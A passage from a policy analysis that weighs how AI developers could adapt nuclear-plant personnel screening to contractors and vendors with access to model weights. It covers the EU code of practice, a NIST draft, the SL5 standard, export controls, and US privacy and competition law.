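It is also unclear whom the term "contractors" covers. It plainly includes a programmer from a staffing firm who works in the developer's office, but it may not include a technician at a cloud company that rents computers to the developer, because the technician works for a supplier and may not know whose weights are on the machine. The code does require developers to restrict physical access to data centers to the people who need it, and to inspect the sites regularly for unauthorized people and devices. A developer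 that doesn't own the building can do this only if its contract with the owner allows it.

Under the code, evaluators' staff need background checks only if they could reach the weights or the systems that protect them. For other evaluators, the firm should have suitable information security procedures and agree to protect confidential information. The contractor in the Mythos case probably wouldn't have needed a check under these terms, and neither would most of Irregular's staff if they could only run tests on the models.

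Another provision makes evaluators harder to monitor. Developers may not store or analyze exchanges between a model and its independent evaluators without the evaluators' permission. This is meant to stop developers from learning the test questions and training their models to pass. But Anthropic found its six runs by searching such records. A developer could protect the tests and still monitor evaluators by getting their permission in advance to search the records for security purposes only.

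After the first check, the code requires developers to review at least every six months which people and software may reach unreleased weights, and to keep the number of people with the least restricted access small. But if a developer relies on the review alone, a contractor who starts a five-week job just after one review could stay on the access list for almost five months after leaving.

Signers must also train people to recognize and report insider threats, and carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing". The code doesn't define that phrase, but it presumably covers tests such as offering staff a fake bribe to see who reports it. Such tests could produce better evidence of how well screening works than the nuclear industry has.

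The commitments are recent, and the Commission's powers to enforce them by requesting information from developers or recalling a model began only on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

### The NIST draft

The United States has no finished equivalent for AI data centers. NIST released a draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026, and the comment period ended on September 25. Guo and Tomlinson found a lack of established standards and best practices specific to the security of these facilities.

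Their draft names contractors and administrators among the insiders who might steal, sabotage or accidentally expose a model. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the power and cooling equipment, the supply chain, and the screening of those insiders to a separate initiative. It therefore recommends checking every request as if it might be hostile, logging who opens what, and requiring a person to approve critical actions.

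This division of the work is sensible if the other half also gets done. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats sophisticated insiders as part of the basic threat to these sites, alongside hostile states. Good logs help investigators find out who copied a file, but only after the copy has been taken.

The draft also leaves some doubt about who is responsible for what. It describes a "trust dilemma" among the company that runs the data center, the developer that owns the model, and the customers who use it, each of which has something to lose if another is careless. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the draft treats security as a shared responsibility but puts more emphasis on the operator. Under the nuclear rule, the licensee is responsible for everyone it lets in. An AI developer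 that rents its computers has no such rule, so it has to settle by contract who screens the technicians and who is liable if one of them steals the weights.

NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, calls for screening people before giving them access to a system, but leaves each organization to decide how often to repeat the screening and which jobs need more of it. The SL5 standard specifies many of these details for AI developers.

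### Five levels for people

The name SL5 comes from a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out security levels for AI developers. Security Level 5, the highest, is meant to withstand the most important operations of the world's most capable hacking organizations. Thiergart and colleagues picture an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The EU code defines non-state attackers as only about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

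Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though this doesn't commit their employers to anything. The March 2026 text is version 0.1 and describes some of its requirements as "significant departures from current day standard practice". It is therefore a plan and doesn't show how developers screen people today.

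The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels by how much damage a person in each job could do. These are separate from RAND's levels, which describe how well a whole organization can defend itself.

| Sensitivity level | Screening and monitoring | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement; accept monitoring |
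| 3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Adds interviews with the person and references | Give notice of travel; accept two-person approval |
| 5, custodians of weights | Same interviews, intensive monitoring | Special handling rules; restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills out a private version of the Standard Form 86, the federal clearance questionnaire. People are rescreened every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. This is much more frequent than at nuclear plants, but the range is oddly narrow. A receptionist would go only five months longer between screenings than someone who can copy the weights. A developer might do better to check receptionists less often and put the effort into screening people who can copy the weights. Neither interval affects a contractor on a three-month job, who is screened only once,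 at the start.

The same scheme assigns a sensitivity level to a supplier's developers, as it does to the AI company's own staff, and requires contracts to pass security requirements down to subcontractors. It lets people start work before their screening is complete if the company has other safeguards in place, which is more lenient than the nuclear rule for newcomers.

The rules for buildings are far stricter. The standard calls any area where people can reach protected models or secrets a "Red Zone". Only people at level 5 may enter one unescorted, and two authorized people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and level 4 employees, needs a continuous escort by someone at level 5, and the company must log what they do.

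If repairs kept a single Red Zone occupied around the clock, the two-person rule alone would require about ten full-time staff. A large data center with many simultaneous repairs would need several times as many. The company might then be tempted to promote technicians to level 5 just so that it needs fewer escorts, which would increase the number of people trusted near the weights. Nuclear plants have the same staffing problem during an outage and screen the workers instead of escorting them, but their full screening is less demanding than level 5.

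Thiergart and colleagues would supplement screening by keeping the weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves" and physically limiting how much data can leave each one. If the weights took up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. At one megabit per second, copying would take about 93 days, so a contractor on a five-week job could copy less than half of the file. The limit is still undecided in the draft. Larger transfers between sites would have to travel on encrypted drives, which shifts some of the risk to the people who carry the drives or hold the keys.

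The drafters are least sure about who should do the vetting. They think their scheme is the best companies can do without the government, but they doubt it is good enough. Companies can collect only the information the law allows, and monitoring may conflict with privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois. The drafters also haven't worked out how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard. They suggest involving the government through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or new legal authority.

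Doubts about private checks are justified when the attacker is a state with $1 billion to spend, which could find or train a recruit who would pass one. Government investigators might know something about the recruit's foreign contacts that no employer could find out. But the citizenship requirement for clearances would exclude many of the people who now build and test AI systems. Government vetting makes most sense for the small group at level 5, including any outsiders in it. For a labeling firm's staff, who can at most use the model, a private check and a tightly limited login should usually be enough.

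## Which nuclear arrangements could AI developers adopt for partner and vendor staff?

AI developers could copy most of the nuclear industry's arrangements for outside workers by writing them into contracts, but two would need changes. Laws on background reports and hiring would limit a shared record of rejected workers. Nuclear plants also allow a grace period in which a returning worker, such as a welder, can start before the plant has finished her checks, and that period is far longer than a thief needs to copy model weights.

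Published proposals answer only part of this question. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo cites the NRC as a precedent for the changes to employment law that screening AI staff might require, but doesn't discuss how plants handle contractors. The table separates published ideas from inferences.

| Nuclear arrangement | Version for AI developers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One accountable party grants access | The developer approves each outsider who can reach its weights | Inference from the nuclear rule |
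| Vendors screen under audit | Vendors screen to a common standard and developers check the files | Passing requirements down by contract: Thiergart and colleagues. Shared audits of screening files: inference |
| Remote access counts as access | Screening depends on what people can reach, wherever they sit | The EU code and Thiergart and colleagues |
| Checks scale with time away | Returning workers repeat only part of the screening | Inference |
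| Adverse findings shared the same day | A developer that suspends someone warns the others at once | Inference |
| Unscreened people are escorted | An approved person watches them on site or online | On site: Thiergart and colleagues. Online: inference |

### Who decides and who investigates

Under the first arrangement, each developer would name one official as the only person who could grant access to its weights or the machines that hold them. A data center operator could propose a technician but couldn't approve her. This would prevent the operator and the developer from each assuming that the other had checked her. The developer would need a contract that gives it the names of the people involved and the right to refuse any of them.

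A nuclear plant has one licensee, but a data center can hold several developers' machines. Each developer's official could decide only on access to that developer's machines. Someone would also have to be responsible for access to shared systems, such as the network, because a person who controls those might reach every customer's machines. The data center's operator is the natural choice, provided it applies the strictest customer's standard.

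Vendors would still do most of the investigating. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard includes NIST commentary under which a supplier lists everyone authorized to do the work so that the customer can confirm they were screened. The list helps, but it doesn't show whether anyone called the references. To check that, developers would need the right to visit vendors unannounced, copy their files and question the original sources, as nuclear licensees can.

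AI developers could share the cost of auditing vendors. If five developers used the same ten vendors, separate yearly audits would take 50 visits, while shared audits would take ten. Vendors with a poor record should get more audits. eCFR's *§ 73.56 Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* requires licensees to decide whether extra audits are necessary based on the number and severity of past problems and on changes in staff or procedures. AI developers would first have to agree on a screening standard, because an auditor can't judge a file without one.

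### Remote and returning workers

Counting remote access as access matters more for AI than for nuclear plants, because so many ways of reaching the weights involve a login. A developer that counted only physical access might screen the technician who replaces a fan but overlook a cloud administrator abroad who can restart the same machine and change its software.

To apply the principle, a developer needs a complete list of the outside accounts that can access its model weights, including those that suppliers use to send updates. Few companies would find this list easy to compile. The nuclear rule also allows a less thorough criminal history check for some remote workers, a weakness that developers should not copy.

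If developers scaled their checks to the time since a technician's last access ended, vendors would not have to investigate her from the beginning for every job. The next developer she worked for would need a reliable record of when and how that access ended. It would then ask her to prove her identity, sign a new consent form and account for what she had done since.

Some evidence supports concentrating on recent events. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reports that most known human insiders became active after joining an organization, and that fewer joined with hostile intentions. Successful infiltrators may be underrepresented among known cases, and the paper cautions that many personnel security practices have little empirical support. Still, a developer is probably dividing its effort badly if it investigates ten years of someone's past but ignores what happens in the following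 two years.

Developers should verify a worker's identity again after any gap in access, however short. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to try. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff. An impostor who can't get hired by a developer may apply to one of its vendors instead.

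### Warnings and escorts

If a developer withdrew a technician's access because it suspected theft, it would on the same day tell her employer and every other developer whose machines she could reach. Otherwise, she could keep working for another developer while the first one investigated. The companies would need to keep a current record of who has access where, agree on what to report, and accept a duty to correct mistakes just as quickly.

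The first message could give only the person's identity, the fact of the suspension and a contact for questions. It shouldn't automatically bar her from other developers' machines. Each developer would decide for itself after hearing from her, which would be fairer because one company's mistake might otherwise be repeated everywhere.

A similar duty could cover failures by vendors themselves. The Irregular case involved a faulty test environment rather than an untrustworthy worker, so Irregular's other customers could have received a full warning that revealed nothing private about anyone. Developers could start by sharing information about vendor failures, since it raises fewer legal problems than information about workers.

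Escorting is the easiest arrangement to copy inside a building. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. An escort might stop a visitor from planting one, but not an employee who can enter alone. Escorts near the machines would also need enough technical knowledge to notice a technician installing an altered network card.

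When a vendor works online, the developer's engineer should approve each sensitive command before it runs. An engineer who only watches the session may cut the connection too late, because a single command can start copying the weights before the engineer has finished reading it. Thiergart and colleagues propose two-person approval for operations on the weights, with at least one approver from the most heavily screened group.

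### A technician with two customers

Suppose that in January 2027 a data center operator assigns a technician to machines that hold Developer A's weights. The operator obtains her consent, investigates her history and sends the results to A's access official, who approves her for A's machines only. She works on them from February until the end of May. A removes her name on the last day.

From June to September she services ordinary web servers outside the scheme. In October the operator wants to move her to Developer B's machines. The shared record shows that her access at A ended favorably, so B can rely on the January screening. She proves her identity again, signs a new consent form and discloses any arrests or outside work since May.

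A nuclear plant would also call her main employer during those months. Here that employer is the operator, which screened her and wants her on the job, so its answer would be worth little. B should get an updated criminal check from someone else and ask for records of any security incidents involving her.

B also shouldn't let her work without an escort while it waits for the results. The nuclear grace period of five business days usually spans a full week. In that time, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry about 750 terabytes, enough for hundreds of copies of a one-terabyte model.

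In November, A finds in its old logs that she attached an unapproved device to a server in May. It tells B and the operator the same day, and B suspends her access. She explains that her supervisor gave her a new diagnostic tool. Two days later, A discovers that its list of approved tools was out of date. It corrects the shared record, and B lets her return. The contract should require the operator to pay her for the missed shifts, since she did nothing wrong.

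Now suppose B rents its machines from a cloud provider. The provider hires the operator and won't let customers vet anyone who works on the machines. B never learns the technician's name, so its official can't approve or refuse her, and its auditors can't see her file. When A finds the device, it doesn't know that she now works on B's machines, so it has no reason to warn B. The operator receives the warning, but B has no contract with the operator and can't make it act.

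The cloud provider may have sensible reasons for refusing. It can't let thousands of customers each veto the people who repair shared equipment, and a list of technicians would be useful to a spy looking for someone to bribe. As a compromise, it could screen its workers to the common standard, give B a code number for each one and let an independent auditor inspect the files. It would also have to act on warnings the same day. B would give up the final decision on access, which a nuclear licensee always keeps, but it would have some evidence that the screening took place. If the provider refused this too, B would have to find another provider or accept that it couldn't know who was handling its machines.

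### What developers have instead of a license

Plants can obtain FBI records because Congress requires the fingerprint check. Under the eCFR's *§ 73.57 Requirements for criminal history records checks*, a plant needn't repeat the check if another plant has used one to admit the worker. The new plant can get the file from the other plant if the worker requests the transfer in writing and the new plant confirms the file belongs to that worker.

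Nuclear plants may use FBI records only to decide on access. They may not use them in a way that infringes First Amendment rights or discriminates by race, religion, national origin, sex or age. Any law that opened FBI records to AI developers should include the same limits.

Without such a law, a private developer generally can't send a technician's fingerprints to the FBI. It can buy a commercial background check, which typically searches court records by name and date of birth. This search may miss a conviction under another name or confuse two people who share a name.

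Developers also have no equivalent of the NRC. Instead, President Trump and six AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, uses the phrase "police yourselves" to sum up part of the agreement.

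Illinois has passed S.B. 315, which ML Strategies calls the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports on a federal bill that would require large developers to undergo independent audits. These audits would help with outside workers only if the auditors also looked at how vendors screen those workers.

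A nuclear contractor that dislikes one plant's screening can't find another plant exempt from the rule, but AI developers have no common license condition, so a data center operator can favor the developer with the least demanding screening. Nevo warns that a company that invests heavily in security when its competitors don't puts itself at a disadvantage, and that companies bear only part of the harm from a theft. Several large developers could improve their position by each insisting on similar contract terms, though they would have to take care not to break competition law.

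### What the law would allow in a shared database

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act would probably apply to a shared database, because it covers organizations, including nonprofit cooperatives, that regularly assemble information about people and supply it to others for employment decisions. It is less clear whether a developer's decision about a vendor's employee counts as an employment decision.

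The act would permit such a database, with conditions. A company needs the worker's written permission to obtain a report. Before acting against her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. If she disputes an entry, the database operator usually has 30 days to investigate, which is most of a five-week job.

These protections conflict with same-day warnings, because suspending the technician's access could count as acting against her. Federal agencies can sometimes delay the notice for national security reasons, but that exception doesn't cover private companies. A report of only a company's own direct dealings with her falls outside the act's definition of a consumer report, so a message from A to B may be easier to justify than an entry in a central database.

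California, where many developers are based, also requires an employer that orders an investigative report from another company to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorization and let the person being investigated request a copy, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. A witness from the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves.

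That objection mainly concerns hunting for spies. Nuclear plants already get workers' consent, explain refusals and let workers correct mistakes, so ordinary screening on the nuclear model would fit California's rules fairly well. Unrequested warnings are harder to fit to those rules, because section 1053 of the state's Labor Code lets a former employer give a truthful reason for a dismissal if somebody asks, but an unrequested statement can count as evidence of illegal blacklisting. Agreements should therefore include standing requests for the reasons for dismissals, though a court might not accept them as sufficient.

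Competition law limits what developers may do with the shared information. If rivals agreed never to use anyone on a common list, the authorities could treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. In 2010, Apple, Google and four other companies settled a Justice Department case over agreements not to recruit one another's staff. AI developers would also be sharing records by choice, whereas nuclear plants share them because a federal regulation requires it.

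Under the safest design, an independent organization would run the database and limit it to security matters, and each developer would remain free to make its own decisions. The developers could also ask the Justice Department to review the plan before they started.

Discrimination law affects both the checks and the database. Employers can't reject people because of their national origin. In most cases, they also can't reject US citizens, refugees or many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally prohibits medical examinations before a job offer, and psychological tests designed to detect disorders can count as medical examinations, so a developer couldn't simply give the nuclear industry's test to every applicant. If one company's decisions were biased, a database that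 made its refusals binding on the others would spread that bias.

California privacy law gives many workers the right to see and correct data large companies hold about them. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a fingerprint or face scan, even for a door lock. In the European Union, private companies generally need specific legal authority to hold criminal records, so a database that is lawful in Texas might not be lawful in Ireland.

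Together, these laws favor a database that contains only a verified identity, the checks completed, the dates of access and whether that access ended favorably. Each company would keep its own evidence and release it only when the law allowed. Entries should expire once the evidence behind them is gone.

### Copying a file and damaging a reactor

Nuclear plants screen workers on the assumption that an insider usually has to enter a building, reach a particular piece of equipment and tamper with it, which gives guards, coworkers and backup safety systems some chance to limit the damage. Someone in another country with the right login can copy an AI model's weights in minutes, leaving the original intact. Once the copy is outside the developer's control, nobody can reliably get it back.

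This affects how useful several nuclear arrangements would be to AI developers. Same-day notice can stop a suspected thief from reaching another developer's weights, but it can't recover any file the person has already taken. If access lists are reviewed only every 31 days, someone whose contract ends on the second day could keep access for weeks. Developers should close outside workers' accounts automatically when a job ends and require a new approval to reopen them.

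Theft also calls for a different kind of screening, because a patient spy may be very reliable at work. Constantin reports Anthropic's warning that governments and competitors could put pressure on people after they have joined. A developer worried about this needs to ask about foreign contacts and coercion, so the Department of Energy's clearance process is a better model for the few people who can copy weights.

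Some differences favor AI developers. A nuclear plant has to let workers near the valve they are repairing, but a developer can have a technician replace a server fan without giving her access to the model weights. The developer can also record every attempt to open a file and block most of them. Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, though someone could still use them to do serious harm in the meantime.

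Tampering is closer to plant sabotage. A contractor who secretly altered a model or its training data might cause damage that nobody noticed for months. Two-person approval and independent checks of changes could prevent that, but limits on copying wouldn't.

### Foreign workers and workers abroad

Nuclear plants can admit foreign citizens, and AI developers could hardly operate without them. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. The estimate doesn't cover data center technicians or other vendor staff, but it shows why adopting the citizenship requirement for security clearances would harm AI developers so much.

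Export law already restricts what some partner and vendor staff can access. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide. Its own foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the restriction on June 30.

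Just Security recommends that developers adopt technology control plans, which defense and semiconductor companies have used for decades. Such a plan sets out who may access controlled technology, how the company screens and trains them, and how it protects buildings and data. Because an AI model can produce controlled information on request, Just Security also recommends that developers log foreign employees' prompts and the model's responses.

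People with more access would face deeper screening. For most employees, the developer would check only immigration status and government lists. People who work with unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests would answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who could move model weights would get the deepest investigation and continuous vetting. This screening is better than a test of nationality alone, since a US citizen can also have a financial tie to a foreign government.

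Just Security writes about employees, but a developer could apply the same tiers to vendor staff through its contracts. The vendor would need to know which tasks expose controlled information, or it might assign a foreign technician to a job that requires a license.

Licenses remain a problem for short jobs. Each application covers one person, who can't do the controlled work while it is pending, so a five-week contract could end before the government answered. Some exceptions help citizens of partner countries, but Chinese citizens have no comparable exception, and the rules for military technology generally call for refusing their applications.

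Screening is weaker when the worker lives abroad, because there may be no US credit history or criminal record to examine. A nuclear plant can comply with screening rules without obtaining a foreign credit history. That gap may be acceptable for someone who labels data, but a developer should require real evidence about a worker's background before granting access that would let them copy model weights.

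### Working without a nuclear-style law

Contracts are the quickest substitute for regulation. A developer can require its vendors to name their staff, meet a screening standard, accept audits, report problems the same day and pass these duties on to subcontractors. It can refuse to pay a vendor that breaks these terms. But a contract can't give a developer access to FBI files or override state law, and a small developer has little power to impose terms on a large cloud provider.

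The federal government could supply some of what contracts can't. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, ordered defense, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, or by early October. It lists help with personnel vetting as one possible part of these partnerships. The memorandum gives developers no right to this help and doesn't specify whether it extends to their vendors' employees. Vendor employees who can reach the weights should be included, because spies would target them regardless of who employs them.

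The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes two routes the group is developing to vet people for the most sensitive jobs. The government could vet them, which the group considers the stronger option, or the group could use its private scheme, preferably with information from the government.

Delays may become less of an obstacle to government vetting. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that the main federal clearance agency is trying to have AI make many small decisions and pass the results to a human. If this works for complete investigations, short-term workers could benefit most.

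Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and give the developer only a recommendation. Congress could also override the conflicting parts of state law for a narrow group of AI jobs. Keeping the intelligence secret would protect its sources, but a technician might lose work because of an accusation she could never see. Any such law should give her an outside review, as the Department of Energy does for people who lose their clearances, by a judge who can examine the secret evidence.

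Technical limits can reduce the number of people who need this treatment. Nevo recommends isolation and transfer limits like those in Thiergart and colleagues' draft, and letting people work with the weights only through tightly controlled interfaces. The draft would also prohibit live programming on machines with direct access to the weights, so that only tested and approved code could run there.

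Suppose 500 outside workers service a developer's machines, but because of encryption only 20 of them could realistically read the weights. The developer could screen those 20 thoroughly and give the other 480 ordinary background checks and an escort where necessary. This would cost less than screening all 500 thoroughly, intrude on fewer people and leave more time for each difficult case.

The remaining 20 would matter a great deal. IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy v3.7*, which covers the people who protect a master key for the internet's address system, warns that two-person controls fail if personnel security is poor. If one approved person in a hundred were willing to steal the weights, two people chosen independently would both be willing only one time in ten thousand. But if one of them could choose or recruit the other, the second person would add very little protection.
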